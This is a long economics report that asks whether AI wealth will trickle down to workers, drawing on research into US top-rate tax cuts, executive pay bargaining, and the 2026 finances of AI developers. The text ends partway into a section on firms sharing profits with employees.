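# Whether gains from frontier AI will trickle down to workers: what studies of US top-rate tax cuts show

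## The claim about AI's gains and the tax cuts it is compared with

"Trickle-down" is a political label for the idea that money going to the rich ends up helping everyone else, because the rich invest it, hire with it or spend it. Americans have mostly used it in arguments over taxes, especially the income tax cuts for high earners that Congress passed in the 1980s and 2000s. In 2026 it has also appeared in arguments over artificial intelligence. A handful of companies build and sell the most advanced AI models. A fairly small group of people and firms own those companies, and their holdings have gained hundreds of billions of dollars in value. Several of the people who run the companies expect the benefits to reach everyone.

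The tax cuts are the best-measured American case of money going to top earners, and economists have spent forty years tracing that money through tax returns and payrolls. The studies' large limit as a guide to AI is that they measure what happens when rich people keep more of their income, not what happens when a technology creates new income. A tax cut doesn't invent products that workers can use or do their jobs for them. AI may do both, so the comparison can overstate or understate how much workers will gain from AI.

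### What AI company leaders and their critics predict

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, made the boldest recent statement of the claim in December 2026. When an interviewer suggested that AI wealth looks concentrated in a 1%, Suleyman rejected the term "trickle-down" and predicted "an insane deluge" instead (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Microsoft's AI chief doesn't believe in trickle-down economics*). He talked about the product and hardly mentioned the owners' money. He said a chatbot now gives the coaching, legal advice and health advice that used to cost hundreds of dollars an hour. As "intelligence" becomes a commodity, he argued, billions of people can use it to produce things of their own, and living gets cheaper, an effect he called "deflationary". A week earlier he had told the news site Axios that the average person would be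 living like a Western millionaire within a decade, but that he expected inequality to get worse for five to ten years first.

Suleyman has some reason to refuse the trickle-down label, because he expects people to benefit through lower prices, which doesn't require the rich to invest or spend anything. But his argument leaves out the people who used to sell the coaching and legal advice, for whom a lower cost of living may or may not make up for lost fees. AI use has also spread unevenly so far. For the second quarter of 2026, Microsoft's own researchers estimated usage at 28.8% in the Global North but only 16.2% in the Global South, and they found that the difference was growing.

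Other leaders disagree with one another about how far the gains will go. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, has predicted universal high incomes and better healthcare, though he called fair distribution uncertain, according to Puri (2026) in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Make Everyone Rich*. Musk has also said that AI will make money irrelevant by 2036. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, expects money to still matter in ten years, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Rejects Elon Musk's AI Utopia* (2026). The investor Vinod Khosla accepted Musk's date, but "only if the politics permits this great abundance," as quoted by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*.

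Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, expects AI to make him about twenty times richer but bring middle-class workers only modest raises, Fore (2026) reported in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp predicts he will get 20x richer from AI*. According to Kitson (2026), in *Palantir boss warns AI may worsen income inequality*, Karp expects his fortune to grow from $15 billion to almost $300 billion and the average middle-class salary to at most double in ten years. Doubling in ten years would take raises of about 7% a year, well above what American workers usually get.

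*No, AI Will Not Skyrocket Income Inequality*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes the fullest economic case that the gains will spread. It argues that AI developers must compete to sell their tools to businesses such as car makers, hotels and insurers, which holds down the developers' profits. Automation then lowers prices, and households spend what they save on other things, which creates jobs elsewhere. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value their innovations created, which gives the argument some historical support. But ITIF's point about competition covers only the developers. A business that buys AI for its own work could cut its payroll and keep the savings if its own market has little competition, even if AI developers compete hard on price.

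The economist Paul Krugman expects the opposite, even if AI replaces no workers. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026), he argues that spending on data centres is crowding out house building and manufacturing investment. Data centres need vast capital but employ very few people, so this shift lowers the demand for labour. He predicts slower wage growth and possibly falling real wages, but not mass unemployment. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* places the boom within an older trend, the fall in employees' pay from 58% of national income in 1980 to about 51%. It also notes that median household income, after inflation, was 39% higher in 2024 than in 1984, so workers can gain even as their share of income falls. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed changing who owns the capital, through a public fund that would receive half the share capital of the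 big AI companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

### Who holds the gains so far

Most of the gain so far is in share values. The clearest case is Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic 2026, pricing notice). Underwriters took up an option on 147 million more, bringing the total to 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic 2026, closing notice), or about $93.5 billion. Nearly all of that went to the company. Existing shareholders sold only 23.6 million shares in the offering, for about $2 billion.

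The owners' paper gains are far larger. Lichtenberg (2026), *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, gives the company's value at the offer price as about $1.5 trillion. Amazon's 14.6% was worth about $161 billion and Google's 13.4% about $147 billion. Together they had invested roughly $51 billion, leaving a paper gain of about $260 billion. To spend such a gain, an owner has to sell shares or borrow against them.

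Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must legally balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. The cover pages of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026), part of its prospectus, describe this duty and a special share, owned by a company that the co-founders organised, which carries 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. Public benefit status does not fix how much of any gain should go to employees, customers or the public.

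In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had about $33 billion in revenue and an operating loss of nearly $1.3 billion. Its first-half revenue was $16.3 billion, more than thirteen times the figure a year earlier, and its operating loss was $693 million, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Excluding pay in shares and some charitable donations, the third-quarter operating margin was 15%. But pay in shares is a real cost to the owners, and it gives staff a share of the gain. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September.

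Anthropic's net loss for the first half was much larger, at $80.7 billion, but about $72.4 billion of it came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender may swap for shares. When the company's value rises, the right to swap becomes worth more to the lender, and accounting rules make the company book the increase as a charge. Most of the net loss therefore reflects gains to Anthropic's investors.

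OpenAI is further from profit than Anthropic. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, with any stock market listing put off until 2027. Its operating loss that quarter was $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion the previous quarter (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). The two companies' revenues are not comparable without an adjustment, because Anthropic counts sales that cloud companies make on its behalf as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales (金融界, 2026, *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元*, a Chinese financial news report).

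Much of the money goes to computing. 字母榜's *AI红利究竟被谁吃了？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on who is collecting the AI dividend, draws on the prospectus and puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at $8.9 billion in the first half, or 55% of revenue. The company has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on the same costs. Its suppliers' industry is profitable. Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, made a profit of $59.7 billion on revenue of $96.2 billion in a single quarter, and the memory maker SK Hynix reported an operating margin of 80%.

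Some companies that supply AI developers also own part of them. Amazon and Google rent computing capacity to Anthropic and hold more than a quarter of its shares. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the advisory newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, reports that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, one of its investors. So a developer's spending can be income for its shareholders even when the developer makes a loss. For now, any profits that could trickle down are at the chip makers and some of the cloud companies.

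Investors who value a company that roughly breaks even at $1.5 trillion expect it to make very large profits later, and those profits would have to come from customers. If the profits never come, the gain in share value disappears before it has reached anyone.

The richest 1% of American households held 32.5% of household wealth in the second quarter of 2026, the highest share in Federal Reserve records going back to 1989, while the bottom half held 2.3% (Beren, 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*). Within the top 1%, the richest 0.1% more than doubled their wealth after 2019, while the rest gained 68% (Osmonbekov, 2026, *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*). The Fed produces these figures by combining quarterly national balance sheets with a household survey that it runs every three years (St. Louis Fed, 2026, *Share of Financial Assets Held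 by the Top 1%*). The figures do not separate AI shares from other assets, so they cannot show how much of the record share is due to AI.

### Where the term comes from

The idea that prosperity spreads from the rich to everyone else is older than the phrase "trickle-down." In 1896 the Democratic presidential candidate William Jennings Bryan described opponents who believed that if the law made the well-to-do prosperous, "their prosperity will leak through on those below." The image of trickling came from a 1932 newspaper column by the humorist Will Rogers about President Herbert Hoover. Rogers wrote that Hoover, an engineer, knew that water trickles down but not that money trickles up. He said money given to the poor would reach the rich within the day, but the poor would at least have held it first.

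Both quotations come from the opening of Risch (2023), *Trickle-Down Revisited*, a review by the economist Max Risch of Carnegie Mellon University. Risch points out that "trickle-down" was never a formal concept in economic theory. Critics coined the term, and the people whose policies it described seldom used it.

The trickle-down idea became tied to taxes in the 1980s, during Ronald Reagan's presidency. His administration defended large cuts in income and business taxes with supply-side economics, which Robert Mundell and Arthur Laffer had developed. Supporters argued that lower marginal rates (the tax on the next dollar earned) and lower taxes on income from capital would bring more investment and growth, and then more jobs and lower prices. The rich would gain first, because they face the highest rates and own most of the capital. Reagan's own advisers later disagreed about the theory.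 Bruce Bartlett complained that politicians had stretched a theory of marginal rates into a defence of every tax cut, while David Stockman said the supply-side argument had been a way to sell trickle-down under a better name.

The slogan "trickle-down" is too vague to test, but supply-side economics makes testable predictions, and so does the branch of public finance that Risch uses instead.

### Incidence, normal returns and rents

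Tax incidence is who ends up better or worse off because of a tax change, as opposed to who legally pays the tax. For example, a city may bill landlords for a property tax, and tenants may end up paying part of it through higher rents. Risch argues that this framework suits the trickle-down debate exactly, because it starts with the person whose taxes the law raises or cuts and then follows the effects on other people.

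Theory alone does not show how far the effects of a tax spread. Arnold Harberger's 1962 model of the corporate income tax assumes a fixed amount of capital and labour and two sectors, one of which pays the tax. Capital moves out of the taxed sector until after-tax returns are equal in both. Under Harberger's preferred assumptions, wages do not change, and owners of capital in both sectors together bear the whole tax. Under other assumptions about how easily firms can replace workers with machines, workers can bear none of the tax, all of it, or more than all of it.

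Later economists built models in which capital can cross borders. In these models, a tax drives some capital abroad, which leaves domestic workers with less equipment and lowers their wages. Jane Gravelle reviewed these models in 2013 and concluded that workers probably bear no more than 40% of the tax in the United States. According to Risch, early attempts to measure workers' share directly produced estimates from about zero to almost 400%.

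Most of those models assume enough competition that no firm earns more than the normal return, the profit an investment must earn for anyone to be willing to make it. Without that assumption, profit can also include rent, which is any profit above the normal return. The term "rent" also covers pay above what was needed to get someone to do the work.

Suppose people will invest only if they expect at least 6% a year after tax. A laundry would cost $1 million to set up and make a profit of $90,000 a year. With a 40% tax on profit, the owner would keep $54,000, or 5.4%, so nobody would build it. If the tax were cut to 30%, the owner would keep $63,000, or 6.3%, so somebody would build the laundry and hire people to run it.

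A software company also costs $1 million and makes $300,000. At a 40% tax rate its owner keeps $180,000, three times the 6% needed. At 30% the owner keeps $210,000. The company would exist at either rate, so the tax cut adds $30,000 to its rent without adding any investment. Its employees gain only if the owner passes some of that on. The rent-sharing rate is the share of each extra dollar of a firm's rent that goes to its employees as pay. At a rate of 10%, the employees would get $3,000 and the owner would keep $27,000.

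Supply-side arguments apply to businesses like laundries. If most of the profit at the top is like the software company's, a tax cut mainly makes owners richer, and any gains for workers depend on a generous owner or a strong bargaining position.

The same split applies to AI, but investors in risky ventures need a large pay-off from the successes to cover the failures, so some of what looks like rent at Anthropic was the return needed to attract investors. Amazon and Google hold stakes worth about six times what they put in. A prospectus doesn't show how much of that return they would have needed to expect before investing.

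### The tax changes

Most of the evidence concerns changes in the top marginal rate, the tax rate on the last dollar earned by people in the highest bracket. Incentives depend on the net-of-tax share, the part of one more dollar earned that a person keeps after tax. The figures below cover federal income tax but not payroll or state taxes.

| Act of Congress | Top marginal rate | Kept from one more dollar | Other changes for owners |
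|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 70% to 50% | 30 to 50 cents | Lower top rate on capital gains |
| 1986 | 50% to 28% | 50 to 72 cents | Higher top rate on capital gains, fewer tax shelters |
| 1990 and 1993 | 28% to 31%, then to 39.6% | 72 to 60.4 cents | Higher corporate rate (1993) |
| 2001 and 2003 | 39.6% to 35% | 60.4 to 65 cents | Top rate on dividends cut to 15% (2003) |
| 2012, in force from 2013 | 35% to 39.6% | 65 to 60.4 cents | Top rate on dividends and capital gains raised to 20% |
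| 2017 | 39.6% to 37% | 60.4 to 63 cents | Corporate rate cut from 35% to 21%; new deduction for many owner-taxed businesses |

An owner-taxed business, which economists usually call a pass-through, is a firm, such as an S corporation, whose owners report its profit on their personal tax returns. These businesses matter so much in the later research because changes in the personal rate affect their owners directly.

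The 1980s cuts were by far the largest. Between 1981 and 1988 the top rate fell from 70% to 28%, which raised what a top-bracket taxpayer kept of an additional dollar from 30 to 72 cents. But the 70% rate applied to income such as interest and dividends. The law had capped the rate on wages and salaries at 50% since the 1970s, so the 1981 act did much more for people living on investments than for highly paid employees.

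The later changes were smaller, but this report includes them because records linking each owner, firm and worker exist only for recent years. For the 1980s, researchers can see what rich people reported on their tax returns and what happened to national wages, but not how a particular owner's tax cut affected the pay of that owner's employees. The decade also had a deep recession and a steep fall in union membership. With the linked records, researchers can use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. For example, they can compare changes in pay at firms whose owners faced the 2013 tax rise with changes at similar firms whose owners did not.

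A study of a tax rise tells us about cuts only if owners respond to the two in the same way. They may not, since employers find it harder to cut pay than to hold back a raise. The studies also cover short periods. Risch warns that added investment may take years to affect wages, by which time other events have made the comparison less reliable, so finding no effect in the data does not prove that none will come.

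### The routes from the top to workers

Money that arrives at the top can reach workers in several ways, and AI alters each of them.

- Top earners may produce more when they keep more. Some of the extra income they report after a tax cut, though, may be old income under a new heading. AI adds new output, but a rise in share prices is not yet output.
- Firms may share rent with their employees. AI developers have few employees to share it with, and adopting firms have many.
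- Owners may invest their gains, pay them out or spend them. AI investment is already enormous and goes heavily into buildings and chips.
- Tax cuts for the rich may raise employment and output across a whole state or country, including at firms whose owners got nothing.
- More capital normally makes each worker more productive and better paid. That depends on how easily the capital can replace the worker, which is where AI differs most from the machines that tax cuts were meant to pay for.
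- Prices may fall, so that buyers gain whatever happens to their pay. This is the route Suleyman relies on, and the tax evidence has least to say about it.
- Public budgets may grow or shrink. A tax cut begins by costing the government money. AI begins with no such cost, but a government that relies on taxing wages could lose revenue if income moves from wages to share values.

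## How much of the extra income at the top was new output

Rich Americans reported far more income after the tax cuts of the 1980s. Excluding capital gains, the top 1% of taxpayers' share of all reported income rose from less than 8% in the early 1970s to almost 17% in 2000, according to *Reported Incomes and Marginal Tax Rates, 1960-2000* (Saez, 2004). Whether that money could spread to workers depends partly on where it came from. If a surgeon performs more operations because she keeps more of each fee, patients get more operations and the clinic may hire another nurse. If she only moves income from one tax form to another, there is no new output to share. If she uses her position to win more of the clinic's existing budget, someone else there gets less.

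Much of the research on top tax rates is an attempt to tell these cases apart.

### The elasticity of taxable income

Economists measure the response with the elasticity of taxable income, the percentage by which reported income rises when the share of each extra dollar that people keep after tax rises by 1%. The 1986 act raised that share in the top bracket from 50 to 72 cents, an increase of 44%. With an elasticity of 0.25, someone who had reported $1 million would report about $110,000 more. With an elasticity of 1, the increase would be about $440,000.

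When her tax rate falls, a lawyer may report more income because she takes on more cases or because she asks her firm for cash instead of a company car, and the elasticity counts both responses alike. This doesn't matter for measuring tax revenue or economic waste, Feldstein (2011) argued in *The Tax Reform Act of 1986*, because a dollar of taxable income lost either way costs the same. But it matters for the firm's clerks, who may gain from the extra cases but not from the switch to cash.

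Martin Feldstein, a Harvard economist, made the estimate that started the debate. *The Effect of Marginal Tax Rates on Taxable Income* (1995) used a Treasury sample of more than 4,000 taxpayers to compare the same people's 1985 and 1988 tax returns, grouped by their 1985 marginal rate. People who had faced a rate of 49% or 50% reported 44.8% more taxable income in 1988, and their net-of-tax share (the part of each additional dollar they kept after tax) had risen by about 42%. Dividing the first increase by the second gives an elasticity slightly above 1.

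Incomes might have risen anyway, so Feldstein also made a difference-in-differences comparison with people who had faced rates of 42% to 45%. Their net-of-tax share rose by 25.6% and their taxable income by 20.3%. The top group's income grew by 24.5 percentage points more than theirs, and its net-of-tax share by 16.6 points more, which implies an elasticity of about 1.5. His other comparisons gave elasticities from 1 to 3. At elasticities this high, a cut in the top rate would pay for much or all of itself, but the top group contained only 57 tax returns.

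Later estimates were lower. Gerald Auten and Robert Carroll compared returns from 1985 and 1989, adjusting for each person's age, occupation, region and starting income. In 1999 they published an elasticity of 0.55 for income before most deductions. In *The Elasticity of Taxable Income* (2000), Gruber and Saez used returns from 1979 to 1990 to study the 1981 and 1986 cuts together. They compared each person's income with what it was three years later, and they included state taxes, so people with similar incomes could face different tax changes. Their overall elasticity was 0.4. According to NBER's *High Income Taxpayers are More Responsive to Marginal Tax Rates* (2000), this means a 10% change in the net-of-tax share changes taxable income by 4%.

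The response came mostly from people with incomes above $100,000, whose elasticity was 0.57. When Gruber and Saez counted income before deductions, the overall elasticity fell to 0.12, so most of the response was in deductions, such as mortgage interest and gifts to charity, and not in what people earned. In *The Taxable Income Elasticity*, Kumar and Liang applied a different method to returns from the same years and found a higher elasticity of 0.75 for taxable income, but still only 0.20 for income before deductions.

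Saez, Slemrod and Giertz (2012) reviewed this literature in *The Elasticity of Taxable Income with Respect to Marginal Tax Rates* and put the best available estimates of the elasticity between 0.12 and 0.40. At the middle of that range, the 1986 cut would have raised top taxable incomes by about a tenth. They found strong responses at the top after every large tax change since 1980, but in each case people had retimed or relabelled income, and there was no compelling evidence that top earners had worked or invested more. They also found no convincing estimate of the response over more than a few years, so the review cannot rule out a slow effect on careers or saving.

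### Why the estimates fell

Feldstein's method overstates the elasticity when the comparison group also gets a tax cut but responds less to it. Suppose the top group's net-of-tax share rises by 40% and its income by 20%, a true elasticity of 0.5. Suppose also that the comparison group's net-of-tax share rises by 20% and its income does not respond. The two groups then differ by 20 points in both income growth and net-of-tax share growth, so the method gives an elasticity of 1, twice the true figure.

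Saez found that between 1960 and 2000, only the top 1% changed their reported income when their tax rates changed. The rest of the top tenth also had large changes in their rates but showed no response in either the short or the long run.

Top incomes were also growing for reasons unrelated to tax, such as new technology, foreign trade and weaker unions. Attributing the whole rise in the top 1%'s income to tax rates gives an elasticity above 1. When Saez allowed for a steady upward trend, it fell to about 0.5. That adjustment may be too large, because some of the trend could be a slow response to lower taxes. But top wages began rising in the early 1970s, before the cuts, and rose fastest in the late 1990s, after Congress raised the top rate.

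Much of the 1980s jump in reported top incomes came from businesses changing how they were taxed. Ordinary corporations pay corporate tax on their profit, while an S corporation's profit is taxed on its owners' personal returns. By 1988 the top personal rate was below the corporate rate, so many owners could lower their taxes by switching. If a family firm that earns $1 million a year in profit becomes an S corporation, its owners' reported income rises by $1 million and reported corporate profit falls by $1 million, but the firm still makes the same goods with the same staff. Roger Gordon and Joel Slemrod traced this shift by studying corporate and personal returns together.

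About a third of the rise in the incomes of the top 0.01% from 1986 to 1988 was S-corporation income, according to Saez and colleagues. Partnership income jumped too, largely because the 1986 act stopped rich investors from using paper losses to cancel their other income. These changes explain why the national totals seemed to confirm Feldstein's high figures, but they don't explain the figures themselves, because he had left out people who formed S corporations and had adjusted for partnership losses.

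The Kennedy tax cuts of the 1960s raised the share of each additional dollar that the top 0.01% kept after tax by about 75%, more than either the 1981 or the 1986 act did, but the group's share of national income did not change. Presumably the rich of the 1960s, who lived mostly on dividends, had less control over the form of their income. The top personal rate was also still 70%, so business owners had little reason to move their income out of corporations.

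The timing of income also misled researchers. Bill Clinton won the 1992 election promising to raise top rates, and many executives cashed in stock options before the new rates arrived in 1993. Saez and colleagues compared the top 1% with the next 9% across that tax rise. They got an elasticity of 0.28 using 1992 and 1993, but a negative one using 1991 and 1994, because top incomes grew faster than other incomes despite the higher rate. When they followed the same people from 1992 to 1993, they got 1.4, partly because some of those people had had an unusually good year in 1992.

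The cuts of 2001 and 2003 were smaller, and Auten, Carroll and Gee (2008), in *The 2001 and 2003 Tax Rate Reductions*, estimated how taxable income responded to them. Carroll (2008), in *The 2001 and 2003 Tax Relief*, drew on recent research into the same cuts and estimated that people in the top two brackets reported enough extra income to recover roughly 25% to 40% of the revenue otherwise lost to the lower rates. The Tax Foundation, the think tank that published his summary, gives an illustration in which cutting the top rate from 39.6% to 35% raises reported income by about 3%, assuming an elasticity of 0.4. Neither figure separates new earnings from relabelled ones.

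Hours of work are a more direct test. Robert Moffitt and Mark Wilhelm used a household survey that asked the same families about their income and hours in 1983 and 1989. With Feldstein's method they got elasticities of 1.76 to 1.99, higher than most of his, yet high-income people did not report longer hours. This counts heavily against the idea that top earners got much higher incomes through extra work, but it is not conclusive, because people can also work more intensely, take more risk or move to a better job without working longer hours. *Behavioral Responses to Tax Rates*, another study of the 1986 act, did find that married women's work was quite sensitive to tax.

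### Bargaining for a larger slice

Shifting income between years can explain a one-year jump in top incomes, but not why they stayed high for decades. Piketty, Saez and Stantcheva proposed in *Optimal Taxation of Top Labor Incomes* (2011, final version 2014) that lower tax rates had made top earners bargain harder for pay.

The bargaining argument starts from the premise that nobody knows what a senior executive is worth. A factory can measure how much one more worker on the line adds, but a company cannot run for several years without a finance chief to measure what the finance chief adds. So pay depends partly on negotiation. Suppose an executive adds $5 million to a company's output and could push the board into paying $6 million. The executive would keep $500,000 of the last million at the tax rates before the 1986 act and $720,000 after it, and so has more reason to push. The company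 produces no more than before, so the extra million comes out of other people's incomes.

Piketty and colleagues call this effect "trickle-up". Their model also allows for "trickle-down", which happens when top earners are paid less than they add to output. Other people then receive part of what top earners produce, so a lower tax rate that leads top earners to work more can raise other people's incomes too. In the model, which effect occurs depends on whether top earners are overpaid or underpaid.

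"Optimal Taxation of Top Labor Incomes" (Piketty, Saez and Stantcheva) estimates how strongly top incomes respond to the share of each extra dollar that earners keep after tax. Its preferred estimates split this elasticity into at most 0.2 for work, zero for avoidance and at least 0.3 for bargaining, for a total of 0.5. The total is based on long-run changes. In the United States, the top 1%'s income share rose from about 8% in the early 1960s to about 18% in the late 2000s, while the amount top earners kept of each extra dollar rose from about 15 to 65 cents. Across 18 rich countries, those that cut top rates most also had the largest increases in top income shares, which implies an elasticity of 0.47. No country had a large increase without a large cut, although Japan had a large cut and only a modest increase.

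They put avoidance at zero because of the evidence on capital gains, which had long been the main way for the rich to take income at a lower tax rate. If the rise in top incomes had been relabelled capital gains, top incomes would have risen much less when measured with capital gains included. That measure rose almost as much as the one without them. This is consistent with the evidence on S corporations, because changes in businesses' legal form can explain sudden jumps around a tax reform and still explain little of a rise over forty years. The test would miss income hidden in other ways, such as in offshore accounts.

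The estimate for work comes from comparing economic growth across countries. If top earners had produced much more in response to tax cuts, countries with big cuts should have grown faster. The United States and Britain made some of the largest cuts, but their output per person grew about as fast as that of Germany and Denmark, which made no significant ones. In the fullest version of the calculation, for 1981 to 2010, doubling the share of each extra dollar that top earners keep after tax raises output per person by 0.8%, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Top-bracket taxpayers earn about a tenth of all income, so a 0.8% rise in total output would mean an 8% rise in their own, or an elasticity of 0.08. The estimate for work allows for up to 0.2 because this result is imprecise.

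Piketty and colleagues' preferred figures imply that no more than 40 cents of each extra dollar at the top was new output. They estimated the part due to bargaining by subtracting the other parts from the total, so any error in those parts affects it too. Their growth comparison also assumes that governments did not cut taxes because they expected slow growth. They acknowledge that if Britain and America cut rates to escape a decline, the comparison understates the benefit of the cuts.

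The split between bargaining and new output makes a large difference to tax policy. Piketty, Saez and Stantcheva calculate the top rate that raises the most revenue, counting all taxes on income together, as (1 + a × b) ÷ (1 + a × e). Here e is the total elasticity of top incomes, b is the part of it due to bargaining, and a describes how much income lies far above the top threshold, about 1.5 in the United States. If the total elasticity is 0.5 and none of it is due to bargaining, the rate is 57%. If 0.3 of the 0.5 is due to bargaining, the rate is 83%, because a high rate then also discourages people from bargaining for money at others' expense.

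### Evidence from chief executives' pay

Piketty and colleagues looked for bargaining directly by studying "pay for luck", meaning pay that rises for reasons outside an executive's control. When the oil price jumps, for example, every oil company does well, and a board that wanted to reward skill would ignore that part of the gain. The study used American data from 1970 to 2010, covering about 550 to 700 companies a year, and measured luck by the performance of other companies in the same industry.

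After 1986, a 1% rise in a company's stock market value went with a 0.37% rise in the chief executive's pay, or 0.95% when the rise in value came from industry-wide luck. The link between pay and luck was stronger than before 1987, when top tax rates were 50% or more, and it had strengthened by more than the link between pay and company value in general. Average wages in the same industries hardly moved with luck in either period. If good times in an industry had made all its workers more valuable, ordinary wages should have risen too.

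They also compared chief executives in 14 countries in 2006. Pay was higher where tax rates were lower, with an elasticity of 1.97, and adjusting for company size, share returns and other measures of performance reduced it only to 1.90. The link was weaker in better-governed companies. It was far stronger for bonuses and shares, at 4.68, than for salaries, at 0.35. A bonus is easier to enlarge without shareholders noticing. But the comparison covers a single year, and low-tax countries may differ in other ways that raise executive pay.

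### Objections

Alan Reynolds of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, makes the fullest case against the bargaining account. Piketty and colleagues attribute the growth in pay for luck to the spread of stock options after top rates fell. Reynolds replies that stock-based pay grew sharply after 1993, when top rates rose. Options went from about 18% of executives' total pay in 1992 to 23% in 2005, and grants of restricted stock (shares that an executive cannot sell until later) went from 4% to 13%. He says the cause was a 1993 law that stopped companies from deducting more than $1 million of an executive's pay unless it depended on performance. He argues that companies were avoiding tax and that bargaining had little to do with the increase.

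Reynolds is probably right that tax rates alone did not cause the boom in share-based pay. But the 1993 tax increase was modest. After it, executives kept 60.4 cents of each extra dollar, down from 69 cents but still more than the 50 cents they had kept just before the 1986 act. Piketty and colleagues compare the years before 1987 with all the years after 1986, and the 1993 increase does not undermine that comparison. However, the comparison cannot show that taxes caused the change, because much else about executive pay changed over the same forty years.

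His point about numbers is harder to answer. By his count, the five best-paid executives at each of 1,000 large companies together earned under 6% of the top 1%'s income in 2005. The true share was even lower, because his total for the top 1% covers only about half of the taxpayers in that group. Jon Bakija, Adam Cole and Bradley Heim found that executives of publicly traded non-financial companies received 24.3% of the top 1%'s income in 1979 and 13.1% in 2005, which also supports his point. Piketty and colleagues cite the same research to show that managers and financial professionals of all kinds account for 70% of the rise in the top 0.1%'s share. Bargaining could explain most of the rise only if it also happens in private companies and finance, where nobody has tested for pay for luck in this way.

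Reynolds also objects that stock options cost shareholders, not workers. Piketty and colleagues concede that the money top earners gain by bargaining probably comes from other employees or from shareholders, and that their formula changes if top earners take only from one another. In that case bargaining would not raise the top 1%'s share. Shareholders include pension savers as well as the rich, so the money presumably comes partly from other top earners and partly from everyone else.

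On growth, he argues that comparing tax rates in the early 1960s with those in the late 2000s ignores the years between, and that Germany and Japan had cut their top rates in the 1950s. This is a fair criticism of the simple country comparison, but Piketty and colleagues also used yearly data for every country and still found no reliable gain in growth from lower rates. Other methods give larger effects. Karel Mertens and José Luis Montiel Olea put the short-run elasticity for the top 1% at around 1.5, according to a Cato Institute summary.

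A more basic dispute is whether the top share rose much at all. Piketty and Saez put the increase between 1960 and 2015 at 11 percentage points. Gerald Auten and David Splinter put it at 0.3 points, after counting government transfers and untaxed benefits and adjusting for changes in what people report. If Auten and Splinter are right, top earners gained much less through bargaining. That would not mean more of their reported income was new output, because Auten and Splinter attribute much of the reported rise to relabelling.

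### The same question for AI companies

The income of AI companies did not follow a tax cut, so it has no tax elasticity to estimate. It can still come from new output, from money that used to go to someone else, or from owning something scarce.

Suppose a manufacturer used to pay a freelance translator $1,000 for each product manual and now pays an AI developer $50. The translator loses $1,000, the manufacturer saves $950 and the developer takes in $50, but the country still has the same manual. Output rises once the translator finds other work, or if the manufacturer starts translating manuals into languages it used to skip. The developer takes in $50 per manual in every case, so its revenue doesn't show whether output rose.

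The tax categories fit AI worst here. An executive who bargains for another $1 million does not change total output, but AI that replaces a translator can raise it while leaving the translator poorer. AI developers' income can therefore come partly out of workers' pay and still reflect new output, but workers won't necessarily share in that output.

Sales growth doesn't show how much of the income is new output either. Anthropic's revenue grew more than thirteenfold in a year, far too much for an accounting change to explain, and customers must expect to gain from what they buy. But if two law firms each buy AI to win clients from the other, both may think the money well spent even though the total amount of legal work stays the same. Part of the revenue also replaces older spending, as when a company switches software suppliers.

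Revenue also overstates what a developer adds. More than half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 went to computing and infrastructure. If it bought nearly all of that from other firms, Anthropic itself added at most about $7.4 billion, and the rest was the output of cloud companies, chip makers and power stations. Adding up all these firms' sales would count the same money several times. As in the S-corporation episode, an increase can be called new output only after checking both sides of each payment.

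The clearest rents are in chips, where Nvidia's profit was 62% of its revenue and SK Hynix's operating margin was higher still. Margins that high suggest scarcity rent, the extra profit a firm earns because buyers want more than anyone can supply. Some of the profit may be the return on years of research and risky investment. If prices fall sharply as factories expand and chip makers keep producing, much of the profit was more than they needed to stay in production. At the loss-making developers, any such rent is so far only an expectation reflected in the share price.

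To separate the other cases, researchers would need records of which firms buy AI, what they sell and whom they pay. If adopting firms grow only as fast as their rivals shrink, they are mostly taking business from those rivals. If the whole industry produces more, the output is new. If profits rise by about as much as payrolls fall, the first effect is a transfer from workers to owners. The history of the tax estimates suggests caution with early results. Firms that adopt AI first may have been growing faster anyway, as top earners' incomes were in the 1980s, and a simple comparison would then credit AI with growth it did not cause.

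Still, new output probably makes up a larger share of the money in AI than of the extra top incomes after the tax cuts, because people are using AI services that did not exist a few years ago. That is a reason to expect more from AI than the tax record alone would suggest. But extra AI output mainly requires more chips and electricity, rather than more workers like the nurses a surgeon needs to perform more operations.

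## Whether firms share their gains with employees

The most direct way for gains at the top to reach workers is for a company to share a windfall with its own staff, which it can do without hiring anyone or producing more. Economists using linked tax records find that firms usually share half of the gain or less, and mostly with their best-paid employees.

### Why pay might follow profit

In a perfectly competitive labour market, pay would not depend on the employer's profit. If bookkeepers in a city earn $50,000, a firm can't hire any for $45,000 and has no reason to pay $60,000. A tax cut or a good invention may lead one firm to hire more bookkeepers, but it will still pay them $50,000. Their pay rises only if so many firms are hiring that the going rate goes up, and then bookkeepers at firms with no tax cut or invention gain just as much.

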